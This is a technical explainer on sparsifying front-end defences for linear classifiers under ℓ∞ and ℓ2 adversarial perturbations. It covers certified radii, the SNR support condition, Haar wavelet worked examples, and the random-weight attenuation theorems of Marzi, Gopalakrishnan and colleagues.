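# Sparsity-based defences for linear classifiers under adversarial perturbation: what they guarantee and what they do not

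## Linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations and sparse signals

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one of two classes from the sign of the total. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are two standard ways of fitting the weights to data. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the classifier wrong, usually under a limit that keeps the change hard to notice. Because the sum runs over every entry, many changes too small to see can together shift the total enough to produce a wrong label.

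Sparsity-based defences rely on the fact that, in a suitable coordinate system, a few numbers contain nearly all of the content of natural inputs such as photographs and scanned handwriting. The defender can keep those numbers and discard the rest, which removes much of the perturbation. Determining how much is removed, and whether that is enough, requires four quantities: the score, the margin, the distortion and the certified radius.

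### Score, margin and distortion

A linear classifier takes an input vector x with N entries and computes the score wᵀx + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N + b, where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the margin is the score multiplied by that label, m = y(wᵀx + b). A positive margin means the classifier is correct, and its size is how far the score can move before the predicted label changes.

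An attacker who adds a perturbation e to the input x changes the score by wᵀe, called the distortion. The label flips when the distortion moves the score toward the other class by more than the margin. Because wᵀe does not depend on x, the attacker can use the same pattern against every input, switching its sign as needed.

In an ℓ∞ attack the attacker may change every entry, each by at most a budget ε. Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible distortion, and here it takes one line:

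|wᵀe| ≤ |w₁||e₁| + … + |w_N||e_N| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |w_N|) = ε‖w‖₁

The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches the bound exactly by setting e = ε·sgn(w), which moves every entry the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign and gives wᵀe = ε‖w‖₁. Against an input whose true label is +1, the attacker uses e = −ε·sgn(w) instead. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, take ε‖w‖₁ as the baseline that a defence must improve on.

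If the budget limits the Euclidean length of e instead (an ℓ2 attack), the worst-case distortion is ε‖w‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The perturbation εw/‖w‖₂ achieves this, and it changes the input most where the weights are largest.

Both results are cases of one formula. For a budget ε in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, the worst distortion is ε‖w‖_q, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting this distortion equal to the margin m gives the certified radius, the largest budget for which the input's label provably cannot change. The radius is m/‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks and m/‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) derives the general version from Hölder's inequality, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) writes out the perturbation that reaches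 the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) illustrates the ℓ∞ case with a cube that grows around x until it first touches the flat decision boundary. The contact always includes a corner of the cube, where every entry has moved by the full amount.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a two-class linear classifier as "already certifiable" and proves, for the ℓ2 case, that there is always a perturbation just larger than the radius that changes the label. Pixel values have a limited range, however, and an attacker who must stay within it cannot always apply the full perturbation. The true safe distance may therefore be larger than the formula gives, but it is never smaller.

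### Why dimension matters, and what the margin does about it

A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, with values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If every weight has magnitude 1, whatever its sign, then ‖w‖₁ = 784 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 moves the score by 78.4. If a coin flip instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The attacker's 28-fold advantage comes entirely from matching the signs of the weights, and it grows as √N for an image with N pixels. A classifier that tolerates random noise can therefore still fail under attack.

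This arithmetic is the core of a well-known account of adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make deep networks fragile, against the earlier guess that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. They fitted logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also fooled deep networks by stepping along the sign of the gradient (the "fast gradient sign method", which is exact for a linear classifier). Their account of deep networks has not held up well. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found that the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear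 pieces of the network, and that gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also judged local linearity insufficient, and attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label but that people do not notice. More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that the cause is the way networks pack many features into few dimensions, while Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point to the very high dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. Both papers report that the field has no consensus. The dispute does not affect the result for linear classifiers, because ε‖w‖₁ follows from algebra.

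Even in the linear case, though, a large distortion is harmless if the margin is larger. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this objection to the dimension argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Adding pixels increases both the distortion and the score, and the ratio between them does not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s to 200 × 200 pixels and fitted a linear SVM at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in either case.

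They also built a problem where the attack fails. The images are 100 × 100; the left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The SVM learned weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. If those weights are rounded to exactly 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 produces a distortion of 500, more than six times the 78.4 above. But the white class scores 5,000 and the black class 0 before the constant b is added, so with the boundary halfway between them, each image has a margin of 2,500. The certified radius is therefore 2,500/5,000 = 0.5. To flip the label, the attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which a person would also find hard to classify.

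The black-and-white problem differs from the hard ones in how far apart its class means are. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with mean images x̄₊ and x̄₋. The average margin is then ½wᵀ(x̄₊ − x̄₋), which by Hölder's inequality is at most half of ‖w‖₁ times the largest single-pixel difference between the two means. Dividing by ‖w‖₁ shows that, for any choice of weights, the average ℓ∞ radius (counting misclassified inputs as negative) is at most half of that largest difference. The black-and-white problem attains this bound, which is 0.5 in its case. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) draws the corresponding conclusion for ℓ2 attacks, that every accurate linear classifier has low robustness if the class means are close together. A preprocessing step that selects the large coefficients of its input is not linear, so the bound does not apply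 to a classifier with such a step in front of it.

### What it means for a signal to be sparse

An 8 × 8 image with a black left half (0) and a white right half (1) has 32 non-zero values among its 64 pixels. The same image is the sum of equal amounts of two patterns, one uniform over the whole image and one negative on the left and positive on the right. In a basis of 64 patterns of length 1 that includes these two, their coefficients are both 4 and the other 62 are zero.

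An orthonormal basis is a set of N such patterns, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. Each pattern is called an atom, written ψₖ, and its coefficient for an input x is ψₖᵀx. An input is K-sparse in the basis if at most K of its N coefficients are non-zero, and its support is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients. Photographs are usually compressible rather than strictly sparse, meaning that their coefficients, sorted by size, decay fast without reaching zero.

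Suppose random noise moves each of the 64 pixels up or down by 0.1. In the new coordinates, the noise still changes each coefficient by about 0.1, while the image's two large coefficients are both 4. Keeping the two largest coefficients and setting the others to zero recovers the image with about 3% of the noise energy, and a sparsifying front end does the same to real inputs. An attacker who knows the basis can do more damage than noise by lowering the left half of the image by 0.1 and raising the right half by 0.1, which puts the perturbation's whole length, 0.8, into one coefficient that the defender keeps.

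Two families of basis are often used for images. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses cosine waves that span the whole image, from low to high frequency, which suit smooth shading and regular texture. Wavelets are mostly small patches of light and dark at various positions and scales, with a few broad ones for the overall brightness. A sharp edge affects only the wavelets that straddle it, so most of the small-scale coefficients stay near zero.

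An atom's spread also limits how far an ℓ∞ attack can shift its coefficient, because Hölder's inequality caps the shift at ε‖ψ‖₁. On a 784-pixel image, an atom of length 1 that covers a 4 × 4 patch evenly has an ℓ1 norm of 4, and one that covers every pixel evenly has an ℓ1 norm of 28. At ε = 0.1, the maximum shifts are therefore 0.4 and 2.8. This is why Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, expect a wavelet basis to work better for defence than a cosine basis.

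Sparse recovery uses the same property to fill in missing data or correct errors. If someone overwrites three pixels of the half-black, half-white image with arbitrary values, the other 61 still fit a mixture of two atoms, and no other two-atom mixture fits nearly as many. A search for the sparsest image that agrees with most of the pixels therefore finds the original. Practical algorithms use faster methods than this exhaustive search.

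### Sparse inputs, sparse weights and sparse attacks

The literature uses "sparse" for three different vectors, and a claim about one seldom holds for another. The input x is sparse when few of its coefficients in some basis are non-zero. This is a property of the data that the defender can exploit. The weight vector w is sparse when most of its entries are zero, which is a design choice. With 50 non-zero weights of size 1 instead of 784, a perturbation with ε = 0.1 can move the score by 5 instead of 78.4, although the margin also shrinks if the pixels with zero weight contained information about the label.

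The attack e is sparse when the attacker may change only a few entries, by any amount the input range allows. The usual physical example of this ℓ0 attack is a small sticker on an object. The ℓ∞ attack ε·sgn(w) instead changes every pixel with a non-zero weight. A front end that discards small coefficients works against a perturbation spread thinly over all of them. But a few pixels overwritten by large amounts can produce large coefficients, which this front end would keep, so defending against a sparse attack requires recovery methods instead.

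### Guarantees for an input, on average, and in tests

The certified radius m/‖w‖₁ holds for a particular input against every perturbation within the budget, regardless of how w was obtained. Much of the theory of sparsity-based defence offers weaker guarantees. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues analyse their front end for classifiers whose weights are drawn independently at random with mean and median zero. Under that assumption, the distortion grows in proportion to N without the front end, but the front end keeps it small with high probability. Trained weights do not look like independent draws. The weight vectors that Tanay and Griffin obtained for 3s against 7s resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, a smooth image in which neighbouring weights are clearly related. An average-case theorem gives a defender a reasonable expectation, but the distortion still has to be computed for the w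 actually in use.

Other claims rest on tests alone. Marzi and colleagues attacked an undefended linear SVM on the same pair of digits and reduced its accuracy from 98.20% to 0% at ε = 0.25. Their pixels ran from −1 to 1, so each one changed by an eighth of its range, half the relative change in the 2014 experiment. For an undefended linear classifier, such a test measures the exact robust accuracy on those images, because no ℓ∞ attack within the budget distorts the classifier's output more than ε·sgn(w). When a nonlinear step precedes the classifier, the tester generally cannot know that the attack was the strongest available. Salvatore and colleagues note that accuracy under a given set of attacks is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since an untried attack may be stronger.

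## Building a sparsifying front end and checking that it keeps the right coefficients

The front end of Marzi and colleagues is a single preprocessing step between the input and the classifier. The defender chooses an orthonormal basis, writes its atoms as the columns of an N × N matrix Ψ, and chooses a number K. For each input, the front end computes the N coefficients Ψᵀx, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies by Ψ to get an image back:

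x̂ = Ψ H_K(Ψᵀx)

Here H_K stands for the keep-K-and-zero-the-rest operation. The classifier then computes its score from x̂ instead of x.

The defender puts the training images through the same step and retrains the classifier on the results. Otherwise, the classifier would keep using weights fitted partly to detail the front end now removes. Accuracy on clean images usually drops only slightly. In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) trained neural networks on images reduced to their largest DCT coefficients, and lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

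If the input x is exactly K-sparse and unperturbed, then x̂ = x. Under attack, the front end receives x + e and has to pick K atoms using the perturbed coefficients. If it picks the atoms that make up x, it outputs x plus the part of e along those atoms and removes the rest of e. If it picks different atoms, it removes part of x and adds part of e in its place. The defender therefore needs to know which attack budgets leave the choice of atoms unchanged.

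### The SNR condition

Let λ be the smallest retained coefficient of x in absolute value, and let M be the largest ℓ1 norm of any atom in the basis. Marzi and colleagues prove that if x is exactly K-sparse, no ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can change the support as long as

λ/ε > 2M

They call λ/ε the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), hence the name of the condition.

The attack shifts the k-th coefficient by ψₖᵀe. By Hölder's inequality, |ψₖᵀe| ≤ ε‖ψₖ‖₁ ≤ εM. Each retained coefficient had magnitude at least λ before the attack, so its magnitude afterwards is at least λ − εM. The discarded coefficients were zero, so the attack can raise their magnitudes to at most εM. All the retained coefficients therefore remain larger in magnitude than the discarded ones if λ − εM > εM, which is the condition above.

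This argument does not depend on the weights w, so it holds for every classifier, unlike the average-case results for random weights. But it covers only the choice of atoms, and the attacker can still shift each retained coefficient by up to ε‖ψₖ‖₁. A better algorithm would not help much, since Bafna and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of the original coefficients against an ℓ∞ attack.

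### An example with eight entries

The Haar basis is the simplest wavelet basis. For inputs with N = 8 entries, its orthonormal version has these atoms:

| Atom | Entries | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√8 | 2.83 |
| ψ₂ | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)/√8 | 2.83 |
| ψ₃ | ½(1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| ψ₄ | ½(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
| ψ₅ to ψ₈ | (1, −1)/√2 on one neighbouring pair of entries each, zero elsewhere | 1.41 |

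For x = 6ψ₁ + 3ψ₃ = (3.62, 3.62, 0.62, 0.62, 2.12, 2.12, 2.12, 2.12) and K = 2, the smallest retained coefficient is λ = 3 and the largest ℓ1 norm of a basis vector is M = √8 = 2.83. The SNR condition therefore guarantees that the perturbation leaves the support unchanged for any ε below λ/(2M) = 3/5.66 = 0.53.

Suppose ε = 0.3. An attacker who raises the first four entries by 0.3 and lowers the last four by 0.3 creates a coefficient of 0.85 on ψ₂ and changes no other coefficient. The front end discards it, since 0.85 is less than 3, and returns x exactly. If the attacker instead lowers the first two entries by 0.3 and raises the next two by 0.3, the coefficient on ψ₃ falls from 3 to 2.4. The front end keeps ψ₃, as the condition guarantees, so the whole perturbation remains in the output.

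The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the true limit for this x is higher than 0.53. The factor 2M allows for an attacker who lowers one coefficient by the full εM while raising another by the same amount. Here the only atoms with an ℓ1 norm of 2.83 are ψ₁ and ψ₂, and they cover the same entries, so an attacker can't do both at once. Whether an attacker can swap a retained atom ψᵢ for a discarded atom ψⱼ depends on the larger of ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖₁ and ‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖₁. For an exactly K-sparse input, the support is safe if and only if, for every such pair, ε times this larger norm is below the coefficient on ψᵢ.

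The weakest pair in the example is ψ₃ and ψ₄. They have no nonzero entries in common, so their ℓ1 norms add up to 4, and the limit is 3/4 = 0.75. At that budget, the perturbation 0.75 × (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) lowers the coefficient on ψ₃ to 1.5 and raises the one on ψ₄ to 1.5. Any larger multiple of the same pattern reverses their order. Checking every pair takes little computation, because a 784-pixel image with K = 16 has only about 12,000 pairs, and the defender computes the norms once, since they depend only on the basis.

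### Inputs that are only approximately sparse

Real images are usually only compressible, while the proof above needed every discarded coefficient to start at zero. The repair is simple. Sort the coefficients by absolute value and call them c₁, c₂ and so on. After an attack, the retained ones are at least c_K − εM and the discarded ones are at most c_{K+1} + εM, so the support is safe if

c_K − c_{K+1} > 2Mε

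The gap between the last coefficient kept and the first one dropped replaces λ. This gap can be far smaller than λ, so a defender who compares λ/ε with 2M for a real image will overestimate the protection.

Adding a third term to the example, so that x = 6ψ₁ + 3ψ₃ + 2.9ψ₄ with K still 2, shows how wrong the original condition can be. The smallest retained coefficient is still 3, so that condition would still allow ε up to 0.53. But the gap between the retained 3 and the discarded 2.9 is only 0.1, which guarantees the support only for ε up to 0.018. At ε = 0.03, the same sign pattern as before changes the coefficient on ψ₃ to 2.94 and the one on ψ₄ to 2.96, so the front end keeps ψ₄ instead of ψ₃. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.085, but the front end's output moves by 4.2, about 50 times as far. Keeping the K largest coefficients is discontinuous, so the front end can amplify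 an attack near a tie.

In a common model for images, the sorted coefficients decay as a power of their rank, c_k = Ck^(−a). The gap between the last retained coefficient, λ, and the next one is then about aC/K^(a+1), or aλ/K, so the safe budget is smaller than in the exactly sparse case by a factor of about K/a. For example, take C = 3.2, a = 1 and K = 16, in a basis with M = 4. Then λ is 0.2, which would allow ε up to 0.025 if the input were exactly sparse. The actual gap is 0.2/17 = 0.012, which reduces the safe budget to 0.0015. This is less than half of one grey level in an 8-bit image with values scaled from 0 to 1, so the guarantee covers no change that such an image can record.

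However, the damage from a swap is roughly proportional to the size of the coefficients involved. In the eight-entry example, they were half the size of the largest coefficient. In the power-law image, they are 0.2 and the largest is 3.2, and one swap moves the output by about 0.28. Violating the condition therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily break the defence. This matters because Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that the support of their attacked images stayed only approximately the same, and only for most images.

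Bafna and colleagues use "approximately sparse" in the standard sense, meaning that the discarded coefficients together have a small Euclidean length relative to the whole image. An image that meets this condition will still look right after compression. The condition does not require a clear gap between c_K and c_{K+1}, so an image can compress extremely well and still have an unstable support.

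### A quick feasibility check

Before building anything, a defender can find out whether the SNR condition is even possible for images of a given brightness. An orthonormal basis preserves Euclidean length, so ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. An exactly K-sparse input that meets the condition with K non-zero coefficients has every one of them above 2Mε, and therefore

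‖x‖₂ > 2Mε√K

For N = 784, K = 16 and ε = 0.1, the image must have a length of at least 3.2 in a two-level Haar basis, where the broadest atoms cover 4 × 4 pixels and M = 4. The minimum rises to 22.4 in a basis with an atom that covers the whole image evenly, where M = 28.

For MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) lists a mean pixel value of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. *MNIST mean and std*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, gives code that computes both numbers from the 60,000 training images. The root-mean-square length of a digit is therefore √(784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²)) = 9.4, and the average length can't be more than this. A typical digit easily passes the check for M = 4 but fails by a wide margin for M = 28. To pass at M = 28, an image would need more than five times the energy of a typical digit. A digit of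 length 9.4 would pass only if the budget dropped to about 0.04.

Passing is a weak result, because the length of a real digit is unevenly divided among its coefficients and the digit is not exactly 16-sparse. The gap version of the condition is much harder to meet, since at ε = 0.1 and M = 4 the gap must exceed 0.8. With pixels between 0 and 1, no coefficient in the two-level Haar basis can be larger than 4, so the sorted list can contain at most four gaps that wide. K = 16 qualifies only if one of those gaps falls between the 16th and 17th coefficients. I expect few real digits to have a certified support at this budget, and a defender should measure the fraction that do rather than assume the condition holds.

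### Choosing the basis

A good basis for this defence has atoms with small ℓ1 norms and represents the images with few coefficients, but these two aims conflict. Single pixels have the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, 1, but most images are not sparse in the pixel basis. Cosine waves represent smooth images with few coefficients, but on a 28 × 28 image nearly all the DCT atoms have an ℓ1 norm above 20, and the constant atom has a norm of 28. Applying the DCT to separate 8 × 8 blocks, as the JPEG format does, reduces the largest ℓ1 norm, M, to 8.

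Wavelets are a compromise between keeping M small and representing an image with few coefficients. Among orthonormal wavelets, Haar has the smallest M for a given depth. After L levels on an image, the entries of any averaging atom sum to 2^L, so its ℓ1 norm is at least 2^L. Haar reaches this minimum because its averaging atoms have no negative entries. Smoother wavelets have a larger M, but they usually need fewer coefficients for a curved pen stroke, which Haar builds from small rectangles.

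The preference for localised atoms is specific to ℓ∞ attacks. Bafna and colleagues' theorem for ℓ0 attacks instead requires atoms spread so evenly that no entry is much larger than 1/√N.

The first paper's theory assumes an orthonormal basis, but its experiment used the Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7 wavelet, which is biorthogonal, meaning that one set of vectors computes the coefficients and a different set rebuilds the image. The SNR condition still applies if M is the largest ℓ1 norm among the vectors that compute the coefficients, because its proof uses only the size of ψₖᵀe. However, the K largest coefficients need not give the closest K-term approximation, the feasibility check needs a correction factor, and the part of the attack that passes through the front end is no longer an orthogonal projection of e.

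Gopalakrishnan and colleagues later used the Daubechies-5 and Coiflet-1 wavelets, which belong to orthonormal families, but the way the software handles the image's edges can still spoil orthonormality. A defender can check this by transforming 784 images, each with a different pixel white, to get the full matrix Ψᵀ, and then testing whether ΨᵀΨ is the identity. The largest ℓ1 norm among the rows of Ψᵀ is M.

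Another option is to fit the basis to the data. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) study sparse principal component analysis as a front end. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training images vary most. The sparse version also pushes most entries of each direction to zero, which tends to keep the direction's ℓ1 norm small. If such a front end keeps the same directions for every input, the attacker cannot change the support and the SNR condition is unnecessary. But the front end and classifier together are then linear, so the limit set by the distance between the class means applies again.

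### Choosing the depth and K

Each level of a two-dimensional Haar transform merges each 2 × 2 block of averages into one average and doubles M. A 28 × 28 image divides evenly for only two levels (28 = 4 × 7), so going deeper requires padding, for example to 32 × 32.

Suppose a black 32 × 32 image contains a white square that fills one of its four 16 × 16 blocks. A two-level transform represents the square with 16 coefficients of 4, and a four-level transform represents it with a single coefficient of 16. The SNR condition gives the same limit in both cases, ε < 0.5, because M and the coefficient both rise from 4 to 16. If the front end also has to keep a small feature with a coefficient of 2, the limit falls to 0.25 with two levels and 0.0625 with four. A deeper transform therefore needs fewer coefficients for large uniform areas but makes fine detail harder to protect.

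The pixel scale also matters when the transform is shallow. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, restate the first paper's budget, which applied to pixels from −1 to 1, as 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. Stretching the scale is harmless because it doubles λ and ε alike, but moving black from 0 to −1 gives empty background large coefficients. In a two-level Haar basis, an empty 4 × 4 block then has a coefficient of −4, as large in magnitude as any coefficient can be, so a front end with K = 16 could keep only coefficients from empty background. Keeping black at 0 avoids this.

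A smaller K removes more of the attack but also more of the image. Marzi and colleagues found that the best values for pairs of digits were between 1% and 5% of the coefficients, or about 8 to 39 out of 784, and that 2%, about 16, worked well for every pair. They also say that a smaller K lets the SNR condition hold for larger perturbations. This is true in the power-law model, where the gaps widen toward the top of the list, but on an individual image the gap at K = 12 may well be narrower than the gap at K = 16.

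Setting K too high also lets some of the perturbation through. If an image has only 10 non-zero coefficients and K is 16, the front end fills the six spare places with the largest coefficients that the perturbation created, so the attacker decides which ones are kept. A natural way to choose K is to retrain the classifier for each candidate value and compare accuracy under attack on validation images. Marzi and colleagues made this comparison on their test images, which can slightly overstate accuracy at the chosen K.

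Values of K and ε chosen for MNIST don't carry over to other data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and that only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white would thus limit an attacker with ε = 0.3 to changing 6% of the pixels. A front end tuned on MNIST should at least outperform this rounding step before anyone credits its wavelets with the robustness. Photographs have many intermediate greys, so the gap, K and the budget must be measured separately for them.

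## Calculating how much of the attack the front end removes

If an attack leaves the support unchanged, the front end applies the same linear operation to the clean and attacked images. The defender can then calculate the worst-case distortion exactly, as with an undefended classifier.

### Two attackers and two distortions

Let P be the projection onto the K retained atoms, given by the sum of ψₖψₖᵀ over those atoms. The front end turns the clean input x into Px and the attacked input x + e into Px + Pe, so the attack changes the score by wᵀPe. Since P is symmetric, this equals (Pw)ᵀe. The attacker therefore faces a linear classifier with weights Pw instead of w.

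Marzi and colleagues consider two attackers. A semi-white-box attacker knows w but ignores the front end, so it still uses e = ε·sgn(w), which produces a distortion of ε|sgn(w)ᵀPw|. A white-box attacker knows both w and the front end. By Hölder's inequality, this attacker can produce a distortion of at most ε‖Pw‖₁, which e = ε·sgn(Pw) achieves. Dividing this maximum by the undefended distortion ε‖w‖₁ gives the attenuation factor, ‖Pw‖₁/‖w‖₁.

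In the eight-entry Haar example, the input was x = 6ψ₁ + 3ψ₃ and the front end kept K = 2 coefficients. Suppose the classifier has weights w = (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1) and b = 0. The weights have coefficients ψ₁ᵀw = 2/√8 = 0.71 and ψ₃ᵀw = −1 on the retained atoms, which gives

Pw = 0.71ψ₁ − ψ₃ = (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

The absolute values add up to 3. The clean score is 6 × 0.71 − 3 = 1.24, so the classifier predicts +1, which I assume is also the true label.

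| Setting | Distortion | Budget that reduces the score to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No front end | 8ε | 0.155 |
| Front end, semi-white-box attack | 1.5ε | 0.828 |
| Front end, white-box attack | 3ε | 0.414 |

The front end raises the certified radius from 0.155 to 0.414. The new radius is valid because the SNR condition guarantees the support for budgets up to 0.53. It is exact because the white-box attack with ε = 0.414 brings the score to zero. A defender who tried only the semi-white-box attack would conclude that the classifier was safe up to 0.828, twice the true value.

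### Theorem 1: average distortion from an attacker who ignores the front end

To find how the distortion depends on K and N in general, Marzi and colleagues use the random-weight assumption mentioned earlier, that the entries of w are independent draws from one distribution with mean and median zero. The mean of |wᵢ| is denoted μ, and the mean of wᵢ² is denoted σ². Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that, without the front end, the distortion divided by N converges to εμ by the law of large numbers.

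Under the semi-white-box attack, if the support stays the same, the distortion divided by K converges in probability to εμ as K and N grow (Theorem 1). The distortion is then about Kεμ instead of Nεμ, so the front end reduces it to about K/N of its undefended size.

The proof splits the distortion into two kinds of term. Writing Pₘₙ for the entries of P,

sgn(w)ᵀPw = Σₘ Pₘₘ|wₘ| + Σₘ≠ₙ Pₘₙ sgn(wₘ)wₙ

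The diagonal entries Pₘₘ add up to K, because each retained atom has length 1 and contributes 1 to their sum. The first part therefore has mean Kμ. Each term in the second part has mean zero, because wₘ and wₙ are independent and both sgn(wₘ) and wₙ average to zero.

We still need to show that the total is rarely far from its mean. The squares of all the entries of P also add up to K, since P is a projection. Adding up the variances and covariances gives K(σ² + μ²) − 2μ²ΣₘPₘₘ², which is at most K(σ² + μ²). (The published calculation subtracts the covariances instead of adding them, but its final bound is correct.) By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that sgn(w)ᵀPw/K differs from μ by more than δ is at most (σ² + μ²)/(Kδ²), which goes to zero as K grows.

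With K = 16, the limit K/N is only a rough guide, because for Gaussian weights the standard deviation of the distortion can be up to 40% of its mean. On a 784-pixel image, K/N is 2.0%, but the factor for an individual classifier could easily be 1.2% or 2.9%. In the eight-entry example, K/N is 25% and the factor is 1.5/8 = 19%.

The abstract of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' workshop paper describes the reduction as "a factor of roughly K/N" without mentioning what the attacker knows. A defender planning for a white-box attack should expect a smaller reduction.

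### Theorem 2: average distortion from an attacker who knows the front end

The starting point for the white-box result is a bound that holds for every w. Pw is the sum of the retained atoms, each multiplied by its coefficient ψₖᵀw, so the triangle inequality gives

‖Pw‖₁ ≤ Σₖ |ψₖᵀw| ‖ψₖ‖₁

The two sides are equal if the retained atoms do not overlap. Marzi and colleagues report that this is approximately true in their MNIST experiments. In the eight-entry example, ψ₁ and ψ₃ overlap, and the bound is 4 while the true value is 3.

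Theorem 2 adds three conditions to the random-weight assumption. The ℓ1 norms of the retained atoms may grow no faster than log N, the largest entry of each atom must shrink to zero as N grows, and the weights must stay bounded. With probability approaching 1, the white-box distortion is then at most a constant times K·polylog(N), where polylog(N) is some fixed power of log N. The attenuation factor is therefore K·polylog(N)/N.

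To prove this, Marzi and colleagues use a central limit theorem to show that each coefficient ψₖᵀw is approximately Gaussian with variance σ². If the total distortion exceeds a threshold, at least one of the K terms in the bound must exceed 1/K of that threshold. The probability that any term does so is at most the sum of K Gaussian tail probabilities. These tails fall so quickly that, with a threshold of K times a suitable power of log N, the sum tends to zero as N grows.

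Marzi and colleagues require the largest entry to be o(1), typeset with a small script O that plain-text copies of the paper turn into O(1). An O(1) condition would exclude nothing, because an atom of length 1 can't have an entry larger than 1. The central limit theorem needs o(1). If an atom is a single pixel, for example, its coefficient is one weight, which need not be Gaussian.

There is also a gap in the proof. Convergence in distribution concerns the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold, whereas here the threshold grows with N, and the errors in K separate approximations add up. Hoeffding's inequality closes the gap and is simpler to use. If the weights are independent with mean zero and never exceed B in magnitude, then for any atom of length 1,

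Pr(|ψₖᵀw| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2B²))

Applying this to all K retained atoms shows that, with probability at least 1 − η,

‖Pw‖₁ ≤ KMB·√(2 ln(2K/η))

where M is the largest ℓ1 norm of any atom in the basis. This inequality holds for every N and does not require the atoms' entries to shrink. If M grows like log N, it gives Theorem 2 with polylog(N) equal to (log N)^1.5.

For weights of ±1 with K = 16, M = 4 and η = 0.01, the bound is 257, or 33% of the undefended value of 784. This guarantee holds for 99% of such random classifiers, but it is much weaker than the 2% that K/N would give.

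### Which atoms the theorem covers

A Haar atom that covers s pixels has entries of ±1/√s, so its ℓ1 norm is √s. The first condition of Theorem 2 limits s to the order of (log N)². On a 1,000 × 1,000 image, (log N)² is about 190, roughly the area of a 14 × 14 patch. An atom that covers the whole image has an ℓ1 norm of 1,000, while log N is about 14.

The original theorem also excludes the finest atoms. The smallest two-dimensional Haar atoms have entries of ±½ at every resolution, so their largest entry never shrinks to zero. The Hoeffding version covers them but still excludes the coarse atoms, which is a serious restriction because coarse atoms usually account for most of a photograph's energy.

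A defender could keep M at 4 by stopping the transform after two levels, but the front end would then need one average for every 4 × 4 block that is not black. In a photograph with no black areas, these averages alone require K = N/16, or about 6% of the coefficients, so K/N stops falling as the image grows.

### A simpler bound on the average distortion

A shorter argument bounds the average white-box distortion without any limit theorem:

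E‖Pw‖₁ ≤ σ·min(KM, √(NK))

The first term comes from the triangle inequality above, because there are K retained atoms, each atom's ℓ1 norm is at most M, and each |ψₖᵀw| is at most σ on average. The second term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives ‖Pw‖₁ ≤ √N‖Pw‖₂, and the average of ‖Pw‖₂², which is σ²K. Both derivations require only that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ².

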